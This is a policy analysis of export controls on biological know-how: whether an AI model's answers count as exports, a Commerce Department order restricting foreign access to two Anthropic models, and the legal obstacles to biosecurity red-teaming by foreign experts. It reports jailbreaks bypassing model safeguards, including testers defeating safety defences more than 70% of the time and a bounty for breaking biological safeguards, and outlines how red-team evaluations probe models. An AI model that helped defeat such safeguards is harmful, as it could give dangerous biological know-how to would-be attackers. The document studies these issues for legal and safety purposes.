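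These accounts can all be accurate. An average of processed applications excludes those still waiting, so a growing backlog may hardly affect it at first. The CSIS sample also leaned heavily towards semiconductors, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites an industry average of 76 days for certain chip exports to allies in the first half of 2025. No comparable survey of biology laboratories seems to exist. A 180-day wait there would leave a postdoc on a two-year contract unable to learn the method for a quarter of that time.

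BIS has meanwhile become much more punitive. It reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis CSIS published in November, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the resulting burden on exporters manageable. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed and that pending legislation could raise fines further.

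BIS still helps exporters. Its staff answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before, though the increase might mean either that the agency was more helpful or that exporters were more confused. By the end of fiscal 2023, BIS had also assigned a special agent to each of 29 research institutions to help them protect work it considered risky. The 2025 report does not mention this programme, which gives universities a particular reason to worry about outreach but does not prove that the programme has ended. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that politicians of both parties have objected to proposed cuts to the agency's budget.

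Heavy penalties and scarce guidance encourage over-compliance, or restricting more than the law requires. A university's compliance officer gets little credit for allowing a harmless conversation but may be blamed for allowing an illegal one, so the safest answer to a doubtful question is no. A scientist who is refused often enough will stop asking, and counts of refused licences will not include the lost collaboration.

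Employers can also over-comply when hiring. In 2019 Honda Aircraft paid a civil penalty of $44,626 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had restricted at least 25 job advertisements to US citizens, or in some cases to citizens and permanent residents. The company had misunderstood who counts as a foreign person under the export rules. Nobody appears to have counted similar mistakes in biology, but a biology laboratory has the same incentive. Excluding every foreigner from a project is simpler than working out which ones are allowed to hear about it, and those excluded may never find out why.

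### Can the Australia Group keep up?

The Australia Group now has a permanent body of technical experts who study new technologies. Previously, it convened experts only when a meeting needed them. Brockmann reports that observers blame the Group's slowness on its consensus rule, a lack of high-level political support and a timetable of at most two meetings a year. The Group has had no major reform in the past ten years.

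Some of the delay is deliberate. Brockmann explains that governments may hold off on a control to support scientific cooperation or avoid losing business, and that many would rather talk to the scientists involved and rely on catch-all controls in the meantime. This is defensible for a technique that nobody can yet describe precisely, but it works less well if the exporters who would have to apply the catch-all controls have never heard of the concern.

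American experience suggests that governments find it hard to impose export controls alone. Between the passage of a 2018 law on emerging technologies and the end of fiscal 2023, BIS identified 46 technologies for control under that law. It controlled 45 of them together with other countries, and the only unilateral control had expired by the end of that period. Even a fairly simple case can take years. Automated peptide synthesizers are machines whose scale is easy to measure, yet BIS asked for comments on them in September 2022, proposed a control in April 2023 and adopted it in December 2024, 27 months after the request for comments.

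Lists also miss some threats, and faster meetings would not fix this. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, explains that AI tools can help design dangerous genetic sequences that do not match any listed organism. A buyer can also order short, harmless-looking fragments separately and join them later. Experts are developing ways to screen for dangerous functions, but these methods are unfinished and there is no central database of sequences with those functions.

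The Group has done less about intangible transfers than about equipment. Brockmann notes that its membership criteria still include whether a country makes, exports or tranships listed items. "Exporter" can include a country whose scientists share know-how, but the emphasis on manufacturers does not reflect the shift in concern towards international research. This could matter for a country with excellent universities and little biotechnology industry.

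At the June 2026 plenary, officials discussed the importance of effective controls on intangible transfers and of the capacity to enforce them, according to the Australia Group. Technical experts reviewed case studies of dual-use research and ways to reduce the risks. The chair's public statement contains no figures on licences, refusals or prosecutions for sharing knowledge, and it announces no specific measures on intangible transfers or AI. The Group agreed to control knowledge in 2002 and its common definition is public, but outsiders still cannot tell how often any member applies it.

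### Why nobody can measure the benefit

Export controls are mainly meant to prevent transfers, and a prevented transfer leaves no record. If a weapons programme decides not to approach an American laboratory because it expects questions, BIS will not hear about it. The programme may then give up, lose two years or find the same help elsewhere, and the value of the control depends heavily on which of these happens.

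Defenders of export controls have some evidence from controls on goods. BIS reported in 2023 that China's main chipmakers had scaled back their development and production plans after the American controls of October 2022, although other causes may also have contributed. Outsiders can observe chip factories and compare their output with earlier plans, but a secret biological weapons programme has no public plans to compare against. BIS says in the 2025 report that its controls as a whole had a "positive impact" on national security, but it does not estimate what would have happened without them.

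Defenders can also argue that the burden is small, since goods and technology exported under a BIS licence made up only 0.4% of American exports by value in fiscal 2023. That fits the Australia Group's claim that controls barely affect legitimate trade. But the figure hardly captures the burden of controlling knowledge, because a conversation between two scientists has no customs value.

Critics have stronger evidence about particular gaps because they can test those directly. Berman recounts that a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006, and that MIT researchers showed in 2024 how easily they could order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. These tests show that suppliers sometimes fail to stop an order, but not that the buyer could have made a virus from what arrived.

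Investigators could test controls on know-how in a similar way. With official permission, they could pose as foreign customers, ask companies and laboratories for controlled advice, and record how many asked about the purpose or refused. No such test appears to have been published. Such a test would give governments a much better measure of compliance than the number of licences does, but it would not show how much a refusal sets back a weapons programme. Studies of how past programmes struggled to pass on laboratory skill offer indirect evidence about that.

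Comparing the United States with countries that have no general deemed-export rule is also unlikely to show whether the rule prevents biological weapons programmes. Such programmes are so rare and so secret that the record over several decades could easily look the same whether or not the rule works.

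## Whether an AI model's answer is an export

An AI company can log every answer its model gives, while a university keeps no record of what its researchers explain to foreign colleagues. If an answer containing controlled know-how is an export, investigators could use the company's logs to count its violations.

The Law Reform Institute, an American legal-policy organisation, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that an AI model's answer can be an export under existing law and that the AI company is probably the exporter. Joe Khawam, who leads the Institute's AI policy work, was a State Department lawyer for more than a decade, according to Just Security. He and the Institute's president also co-wrote the article by Bloomfield and colleagues, which makes the same argument about biological information, so the two articles are not independent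 support.

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published guidance on whether a model's answer is an export. The Commerce Department came closest in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but its order covered the models as a whole and lasted only 18 days.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a user in Brazil asks an American chatbot how to produce a listed toxin, and the chatbot describes a working method that nobody has published. The Institute's argument has four steps:

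1. Export rules define controlled information by its content, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote it.
2. The Brazilian user is a foreign person and receives the information.
3. The company that built and runs the model gave the user access and chose the safeguards, so it controls the release.
4. The company is therefore the exporter, and it can owe civil penalties even if it never meant the model to give such answers.

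The point about content is the easiest to accept, because the EAR define technology as information necessary for certain activities and do not mention an author. A company that used software to work out a production process could hardly claim that the result was uncontrolled because a computer had done the calculations. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* similarly describes the classification of datasets under the ITAR as depending on what the information is, not on file type.

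A model's recipe for a toxin may be convincing but wrong. A recipe that does not work is not necessary for producing anything, so it is arguably not technology under export controls. This distinction is of little use to an AI company, which often cannot tell which answers are wrong without having someone make the toxin.

The second step also causes little difficulty. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical of the government's power to restrict access to models, but accepts that a model's answer is "obviously released to a user". The answer leaves the United States if the user is in São Paulo, and is a deemed export if she is in Boston on a work visa. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) decided that foreign customers who use software on an American server do not receive an export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology".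 BIS did not elaborate, but the remark leaves room to treat what the server sends back as an export.

### Who the exporter is

The third step is the weakest. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has authority from a main party to the transaction to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. The Institute concludes that the company is the exporter partly by elimination, since the foreign user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter.

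BIS (2009) reached a different result for companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. It reasoned that a foreign user who sends data produced with that capacity out of the United States gets the main benefit, but cannot be the exporter because an exporter must be in the United States. The provider is not the exporter either, unless it acts as the user's agent. Data can therefore leave the country without anyone being the exporter. The Institute overlooks this possibility in its argument by elimination. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), BIS issued a second opinion in 2011 that relied on the 2009 one to conclude that providers did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintained their systems.

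AI companies would be unwise to rely on these opinions. The provider in 2009 supplied computing power and could not see what programs its customers ran, whereas an AI company supplies the program that composes the answer. BIS also said in 2009 that a provider's own unpublished instructions or consulting on how to use its service would be subject to the EAR. A chatbot's advice on producing a toxin is much more like consulting than like rented computing power. BIS also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The Institute's conclusion is therefore plausible, but BIS would have to explain why its earlier reasoning does not apply, especially the part about who benefits, since the person who asks for an answer usually benefits most from it.

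Strict civil liability, the fourth step, applies to the exporter but does not help establish who the exporter is. It matters most when a user jailbreaks a model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The Institute argues in Just Security that a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company, and cites research in which professional testers got past safety defences more than 70% of the time. A company could reply that it did not "determine and control" an answer it had tried to prevent. This would be more convincing from a company with strong safeguards than from one with none. Criminal charges would be much harder to bring, since prosecutors in the Roth case had to prove that he knew his conduct was illegal.

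Section 744.6 of the EAR applies no matter who the exporter is. In its 2009 opinion, BIS said that the section applies to cloud services even when the services themselves are not subject to the EAR. An American AI company that knows a user is working on a biological weapon would therefore need a licence to help, whether or not its answers are exports.

### The Institute's test of four developers' models

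The Institute also tested whether models can produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether items fell under the regulations. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. They asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

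The Institute presents the result as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and the classifications were an expert's judgement, not rulings by DDTC. The Institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, to avoid showing people how to get around the rules.

The test therefore shows nothing specific about biology. Weaponised biological agents are only a small part of the Munitions List, and the test did not cover the EAR, which control most know-how about dangerous pathogens. Other evidence suggests that models can give controlled answers about biology. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in mid-2025 four American developers disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. But expertise alone does not make an answer controlled, since an expert answer may only repeat what is already in the journals.

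### Answers drawn from public sources

Models learn largely from public text, so the exemption for published information is an AI company's best defence. The Institute gives three reasons why it will not always work. Models can combine scattered facts into something that no single source contains. Some public sources, such as ordinary websites, may count as published under the EAR but not under the ITAR. A reply to one user is not a publication, because the public does not receive it.

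The last reason is correct but matters only when the information is new. If a chatbot repeats a method from a journal article, the method is already public, and sending it to one person is no more an export than emailing the article. If the method is new, the company would have only a weak argument that letting anyone ask the chatbot the same question makes the method public. Nobody can read the method until the model generates it, and the next user may get a different answer.

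Synthesis is a harder problem. The same problem arises when a human consultant compiles a guide from public papers, but a model can do this for millions of people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), the law firm Steptoe considered the possibility that BIS might someday treat a new compilation of public data as controlled, even if a person could have assembled it. Steptoe thought this would go well beyond the agency's existing guidance and be difficult to administer.

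The table applies the EAR to four answers about growing a listed bacterium.

| Answer | Published? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a method from a journal | Yes | The information is already public |
| Puts steps from thirty public papers in order | Probably | A careful reader could have done the same |
| Works out an effective new step that no source contains | Probably not | Nobody has made it available |
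| Repeats a company's confidential protocol from the training data | No | The protocol was never public |

There is a realistic risk that a model will reveal a confidential protocol, because researchers have induced models to reproduce their training data, as Steptoe notes. A developer can reduce this risk by screening the training data. It has much less control over whether the model produces a new step, since even a model trained entirely on public papers may do so. The developer also can't easily tell a new step from one in an obscure thesis, although the law treats them very differently.

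The Institute's reading would also apparently make it riskier for an AI company to give one scientist a controlled answer privately than to post it on an open website, because publication appears to free a method from the EAR. This problem comes more from the exemption for published material than from the Institute's argument, but it gives BIS a reason to be careful about applying the rules to answers one at a time.

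Free-speech law might limit such controls too. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, write that the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection. None of the cases on encryption and gun files concerned text a model had written.

### Who exports when the weights are open

The Institute limits its argument to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Some developers instead release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The table extends the Institute's reasoning to such models and assumes in each case that the answer contains controlled know-how.

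| Arrangement | Likely exporter |
|---|---|
| An American company runs its own closed model for a user in Brazil | The company |
| An American company offers the same user a chatbot based on someone else's open model | The company that runs the chatbot |
| The user rents an American server and installs an open model on it | Nobody, if BIS follows its 2009 opinion |
| The user downloads an open model and runs it in Brazil | Nobody, because the answer was never in the United States |
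| An American asks a chatbot and emails the answer to Brazil | The American |

An answer generated abroad can be subject to American rules. Steptoe explains that foreign technology falls under the EAR if controlled American technology makes up more than a certain share of its value. In principle this could apply to an answer based on controlled American training data, but nobody may be able to tell which data produced the answer, let alone what they were worth.

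The Institute's argument therefore makes companies responsible for their models' answers if they keep control of the models and can still refuse a request. A developer that releases the weights can no longer refuse requests, so it is probably not responsible for the answers.

### Entry 4E091 and the control of weights

The US government has tried to control model weights directly. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes weights as essentially the "knowledge" of a model. Weights fit export law better than answers do because they are stored in a file, so it is clear whether someone has sent them.

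In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a number that a developer can calculate. It did not apply to weights that were already "published" as the EAR defines the term. According to *The open weight paradox*, this exclusion automatically exempted every open model, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

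The entry never had any practical effect. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and noted that the government had never enforced it. The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government still has the power to try again because, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out, the underlying export control statute and regulations remain in force.

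Even strict enforcement of 4E091, the control on model weights, would not have settled whether a model's answer is an export. Controlling weights stops a foreign laboratory from running its own copy of a model without the safeguards, but it does not apply when a user asks the original model a question, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

BIS's November rule also deals with remote use, in this case of chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the requirement applies to the export of the chips themselves, BIS did not need to claim that using a computer remotely is an export.

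### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department made that kind of claim in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Another company then told officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the model's hacking abilities. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model.

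According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not reliably separate its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against exports that might be diverted to the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department applied these grounds to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Treating access to a model as an export was also new, since companies had relied on BIS's cloud opinions for years.

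Harvard Law Review sets out the best case against the department. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or source code. The department might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. But the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

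Congress seems to have shared these doubts. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Rozenshtein still thinks the definition of technology "arguably" covers particular dangerous answers. These positions are consistent because an answer can explain how to make a toxin, whereas opening a chatbot account reveals nothing about the method. The objections to the June order therefore don't apply to the Institute's argument, which concerns answers that a user has actually received.

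No court ruled on the order while it was in force. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, lost access and sued on 23 June, arguing that no existing classification covers cloud access to models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

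### The trilemma

If the Institute is right, every AI company that serves foreign users faces what it calls a trilemma, a choice among three unattractive options.

The company would have to classify each answer, but an expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, and a chatbot replies in seconds. The company would also have to know the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. In the Institute's examples, a Canadian in Canada might need no licence, a South African in the United States might trigger the deemed-export rule, and a Russian in Russia might not be allowed the information.

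Refusing everything that might be controlled would ruin the product for ordinary users, because the EAR and the ITAR together cover so much of engineering, computing and manufacturing. Those users could switch to foreign models, many of which are open. Lawfare reports that Singapore's national model is already built on Qwen, a Chinese model.

**Carry on as before.** The company would then risk penalties for exports it did not notice.

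The events of June support the Institute's point about nationality. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving Americans but could not do so at short notice. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. That information could help with customers who are willing to prove who they are, but the company could not use it to determine which answers are controlled.

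The trilemma is less severe for biology alone. Refusing to answer is ruinous only if a company has to do it for every subject on the control lists, and unpublished methods for producing listed pathogens and toxins are a very small part of what people ask about. A company that refused to give anyone these methods would not need to know anyone's nationality. It would still have to recognise which answers contained them, and some legitimate scientists would lose help that the law allows.

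The Institute recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones elsewhere. It also wants officials to consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes the disagreement behind this second recommendation. When a government controls an ability that is already widespread, American companies lose business and the controls keep little from adversaries. But if it waits for proof that an ability is new, it may act too late, because nobody can take the ability back once it has spread.

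## Testing AI models for biological risk under export rules

To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, an AI company has testers ask the model for that help. A useful answer may contain controlled know-how, and the company may then need an export licence before a foreign colleague can see it. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in December 2025 that these rules, which are meant to prevent biological weapons, may be increasing the danger because they give companies a reason to test less.

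The usual exemptions rarely apply. Testers keep dangerous results confidential, so the results are neither published nor fundamental research.

Testers set a model long tasks, such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and drafting a laboratory protocol for it. They also ask short factual questions, have the model engineer harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and hold extended conversations to see whether it would make an attacker more skilful. They record how easily they can get around its safeguards. Companies hire outside testers such as Deloitte Consulting and work with the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that the institute began ongoing testing of its biological safeguards in May 2025, not tied to a single product launch.

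### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose three experts test a model at a company in San Francisco. One is an American citizen, and the others are a Briton and a Brazilian on work visas. Under the deemed-export rule, telling the Briton something counts as an export to the United Kingdom, a member of the Australia Group. Telling the Brazilian the same thing counts as an export to Brazil, which is not a member.

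The American starts by writing questions and an answer key. Questions taken from journal articles can be shared with anyone. A question about an unpublished method may reveal very little, but its answer may contain the whole method. If the Brazilian writes a question from her own knowledge and gives it to the American, she exports nothing, because the recipient is American.

The Briton then puts the questions to the model and records its answers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), which shares two authors with the December article, warns that an evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it. The risk is higher than with a public chatbot because models inside a company may not yet have their safeguards. This warning depends on the unsettled view that a model's answer can be an export. The American then marks an answer, points out a step that would fail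 and tells the Briton how to fix it. This exchange is less debatable because it is ordinary technical advice from one person to another. The correction may also be more useful than the model's answer.

If the team's report quotes the model's best answers, it contains any know-how in them. If an American tester in Washington emails that report to a British colleague in Palo Alto, Bloomfield and colleagues would treat the email as an export to the United Kingdom. A report that gives only scores contains no method, so neither set of rules should apply to it. The scores may be enough for managers to decide on a release, but anyone checking the scores needs the transcripts.

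Finally, engineers build a safeguard, such as a filter trained on examples of answers the model should not give. An engineer who reads the examples receives the know-how in them, but one who trains the filter without opening the files probably does not, because BIS does not count potential access as a release.

The table shows which rules could apply to each expert, assuming that everyone is in the United States and that the answers are accurate and unpublished unless otherwise noted.

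| What the expert receives | American | Briton | Brazilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions taken from journal articles | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Answer key with a method for growing the plague bacterium | Neither | EAR, no licence | EAR, licence |
| Model's answer with a method for producing ricin | Neither | EAR, licence | EAR, licence |
| Report quoting technical data on a weaponised anthrax strain | Neither | ITAR, approval | ITAR, approval |
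| Report with scores only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Answers about growing the plague bacterium, read while building a filter | Neither | EAR, no licence | EAR, licence |

One evaluation may cover all three agents, so a single set of transcripts could need permission from both the Commerce and State departments. The company cannot sort the answers beforehand, because the test is meant to find out what the model will say.

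### The legal routes and their limits

The easiest route is to share only technology that needs no licence, which under the EAR includes much of what a company would want to show to nationals of Australia Group countries. But Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian researcher who writes prompts about making ricin, one of the two toxins whose technology needs a licence even for Canada.

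An exception called GOV lets companies send controlled technology to a foreign government ministry or agency, or an international organisation, that is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. The recipient must use it for official purposes. The exception might allow a company to work with a health ministry outside the Australia Group, but it would not help the company hire the Brazilian as a private expert.

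BIS and the State Department's DDTC can also issue licences that cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties over several years. The company then waits only once, but Bloomfield and colleagues put that wait at a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish an evaluation in weeks. A multi-year licence works well for a permanent team but helps much less when the company calls in a specialist at short notice because a model has done something unexpected. The ITAR version must also specify the technical data it covers, which is difficult when nobody knows what the model will produce.

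The ITAR exemptions for close allies leave out biological agents, so a British expert needs approval just as a Brazilian one does. The State Department's policy is to deny such licences for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, companies may have to exclude some employees from certain weapons-related evaluations, but not from all work with their models.

The same article recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, the written schemes that laboratories already use to limit who learns what. An AI company's plan would record prompts and answers, since a log of opened files would miss know-how that a model generates on request. The company would check most employees only for immigration status and against government blacklists, but it would also review the foreign contacts of people who run biological evaluations. The recommendation is sensible, but the logs would become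 a collection of controlled know-how that the company has to guard. Californian law also complicates the vetting, because it lets employees request certain background reports, and a company may not want to show an employee its suspicions about foreign influence.

A company could avoid most of this by using only testers who are not "foreign persons" under the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the tests would suffer because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. They cite a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped fix them. One paper is weak evidence, and the countries where the researchers worked do not establish their citizenship. Just Security adds that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated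 in 2023. That figure includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, and it counts AI researchers, not biologists. The loss of expertise is probably real, but nobody seems to have measured it. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name an evaluation that a company delayed or cut back because of export rules.

### Could testing itself count as helping a weapon?

A team made up entirely of Americans would still have to consider section 744.6, which forbids US persons from providing services they know "may assist or benefit" the design of a biological weapon. The team would have to ask whether a tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon has assisted in designing one.

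Bloomfield and colleagues think the answer should be no, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. The text also gives the researcher a good defence, since she knows of no weapons project that her work might help and is working to prevent one. But the section does not mention safety testing, and a cautious lawyer could point out that the transcript describes a design and that she asked for it. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but she could go to prison if her lawyer is wrong, so she has reason to stop before asking the most revealing question. A short statement from BIS would remove the doubt.

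### OpenAI's request and the proposed safe harbour

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House to have BIS and DDTC either issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or confirm that companies need none (Lehane, 2025). The aim was to let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licence process. The request is evidence that a major developer considers licensing a real obstacle, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in lighter rules, and the same submission asks for relief from many others.

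The request also covers "other sensitive domains" and does not say who would vet the personnel or how. In the next paragraph of the submission, OpenAI asked the Justice Department for immunity for companies that test whether their models can produce child abuse material. It was more precise there, proposing strict containment and test protocols cleared by a specialised office of the department or a reputable outside body. An export authorisation with comparable conditions would be much easier to defend.

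Bloomfield and colleagues propose something closer to that. BIS and DDTC would first publish guidance in which they explain which licences suit evaluations, promise faster reviews with guaranteed response times, and confirm that genuine evaluations need no licence under section 744.6. They would then create a safe harbour through a licence exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Companies that met its conditions could share test material without applying each time.

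Under the proposal, only approved organisations could use the safe harbour. The suggested conditions would limit it to foreign experts from specified low-risk countries, require biosecurity procedures and staff screening, and have companies keep records for government review and periodic audits. Similar relief would cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which companies usually run at the same time as biological tests.

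Under these conditions the Briton could probably see the ricin and anthrax material without a separate licence, but the conditions might not help the Brazilian. They also fit employees and contractors better than members of the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), OpenAI has offered individuals up to $50,000 for defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards. A foreign entrant who succeeded might receive controlled know-how, so the safe harbour could cover such a contest only if OpenAI screened the entrants.

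The obvious danger is that more people would handle the most harmful answers a model can give. Screening these people reduces that danger but cannot remove it, because a trusted expert may misuse the material. Officials would also need to define what counts as a genuine evaluation, or a company could describe ordinary product development as safety testing. Audits would help, because an auditor can check whether the company used the results to build safeguards or decide whether to release the model.

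Bloomfield and colleagues concede that export controls also encourage testing. If a company may be liable when its public model gives foreigners controlled information, it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model can reveal. This incentive is weakened because a company that runs the test and releases the model anyway can no longer claim it did not know the risk. But a company that skips the test can still be liable, since civil liability does not depend on knowledge. On balance, the threat of liability probably encourages testing, provided the company can test lawfully.

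### The government's response in 2026

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published guidance or an exemption for biosecurity evaluations, including those done by outside evaluators. The Congressional Research Service mentioned none in its 16 November review of federal action on AI and biosecurity. The agencies may have privately granted licences to individual companies, but that would not help anyone else work out what the law allows.

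Several measures dealt with related issues. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to review a model before its release. HSF Kramer says the scheme focuses on hacking and other national security concerns. Giving a model to American officials is not an export, but the scheme does not exempt a company from export rules when it shares test results with its own foreign staff. A presidential memorandum that same month told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by helping to vet personnel. This could make a control plan easier to run, since the government could keep sensitive findings about an employee to itself and give the company only a recommendation. But in July, Just Security was still calling for a published framework on how companies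 should vet foreign staff.

The White House's July 2026 policy against high-risk life-science research exempts purely computational work, even developing software that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern is involved. The policy does not change the export rules, but it is an example of officials deciding what to leave unrestricted while writing a restriction.

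Anyone who restricts know-how should exempt the people who work on defences, because they need to handle the dangerous material to recognise and block it. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, for example, also barred the company's own foreign employees from using the two models, so any who were testing them for faults had to stop. According to Mayer Brown, the department's second letter exempted those employees, but only for Mythos 5. They had to wait four more days before they could lawfully use Fable 5, the model whose safeguards had caused the alarm.

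## How far the precedent carries to AI help with biology

An AI company that helps anyone with any biology question may one day tutor a poisoner, and one that refuses them all will fail a great many doctors, students and vaccine developers. Export controls look like a useful model because governments have restricted know-how for decades without closing down open science. The argument for copying them has five premises:

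1. Know-how is a real bottleneck, so withholding it can prevent or delay a weapon.
2. A supplier can sort help by the activity it would serve.
3. Public information can stay free without defeating the purpose.
4. Suppliers can identify and vet the people they help.
5. Someone accountable can decide borderline cases.

If all five conditions hold for AI, a developer could answer most biology questions for everyone, reserve help with a few activities for people it has checked, and pass doubtful cases to someone who has to justify the decision. A company that sells fermenters meets these conditions fairly well, but an AI company meets them less well because, at the outset, it doesn't know its users, draws on public sources, and has only a few seconds for each answer.

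### Is know-how the bottleneck?

Scholars of past weapons programmes mostly think that written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes needed more than money, materials and documents. Much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. When Soviet officials moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, they sent documents and experienced staff, but the plant still needed years to get the process working. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) makes a related argument about newer biotechnology. After American scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, many commentators treated the published method as a recipe, but Vogel found that the work still relied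 on hands-on laboratory skills.

This history supports the premise but makes it harder to apply to AI. If people learn the decisive skill from one another in the lab, a chatbot may be a poor teacher of it. The more tacit the knowledge, the stronger the case for controlling training and consulting, and the weaker the case for controlling text.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody received a protocol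 or human guidance, and the models ran without their safety filters, so refusals cannot explain the results.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

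For the argument from precedent, the overall failure rate matters more than the gap between the groups. All 153 participants were novices with access to the open internet, and 144 did not finish in the eight weeks. Public information was not enough for most of them, which is good evidence of a bottleneck. But a weapons programme can take longer and hire trained people. The trial also had no group with a human teacher, so it cannot show whether the kind of help that export rules traditionally cover would have made more difference than a chatbot.

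The models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. No trial as large as Hong and colleagues' appears to have tested whether the newer models help novices do laboratory work. Written tests are an imperfect substitute for such a trial. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* rates the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, above textbook-style tests because it targets tacit knowledge. But models were already beating experts on troubleshooting tests when the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled to get usable help from them.

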